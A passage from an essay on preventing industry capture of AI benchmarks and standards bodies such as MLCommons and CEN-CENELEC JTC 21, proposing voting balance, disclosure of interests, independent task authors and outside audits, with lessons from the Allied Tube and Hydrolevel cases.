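A balance rule limits how many votes any one interest can hold. It could have stopped Allied Tube and its allies, whose recruits made up more than a quarter of the voters. But it works only if the other interests turn up, which costs money. The EU gives ANEC, a consumer group, an average of €1.37 million a year for all its work on standards, and gives the European Trade Union Confederation €366,000. It has also helped smaller interests take part, and a small-business group now leads the JTC 21 working group on risk and quality management. Yet these groups have no vote on the final standards. MLCommons could start by giving non-profit members the same vote as companies that pay the same fee.

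Disclosing interests takes less effort. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2011) considers participation in standards work ethical when the parties are balanced, disclose their personal interests and act in good faith. A list of employers wouldn't have been enough in Hydrolevel's case, because the damage came from a secret collaboration on a letter. A group should therefore also record who proposed each rule, who drafted it and who withdrew from the decision. Consultants should name the clients they represent. JTC 21's online platform falls well short of this, listing only the national body that appointed each expert.

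Even with disclosure, a vendor may write tasks that suit its own product. Independent task authors address this problem. For a refund test, MLCommons could pay several retailers to contribute cases, have someone without a product to sell choose among them, and withhold the final set from all vendors until the test begins. The set would need to include difficult cases that make the retailers look bad, such as legitimate refunds that their staff refused. This would cost more than accepting free data from a vendor, and whoever paid would still have some influence over the choice of subject.

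An outside auditor could examine what the public can't see, including private tasks, votes and unpublished scores. This matters most for private evaluators, which *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) defines as organisations that hide some or all of their evaluation process. ASME's failed investigation is a good reason not to let a group audit itself. But an auditor whom the group chooses and pays has an incentive to be lenient, so buyers or a public body should appoint the auditor and guarantee that the findings will be published.

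Disclosure should come first, because a consortium could start next month at almost no cost. It could publish which topics it has refused, who wrote each rule and the number of private runs behind each score. Tasks written by buyers would probably improve the tests more, but they need funding. Full audits make the most sense for scores that buyers rely on for large purchases or that regulators use.
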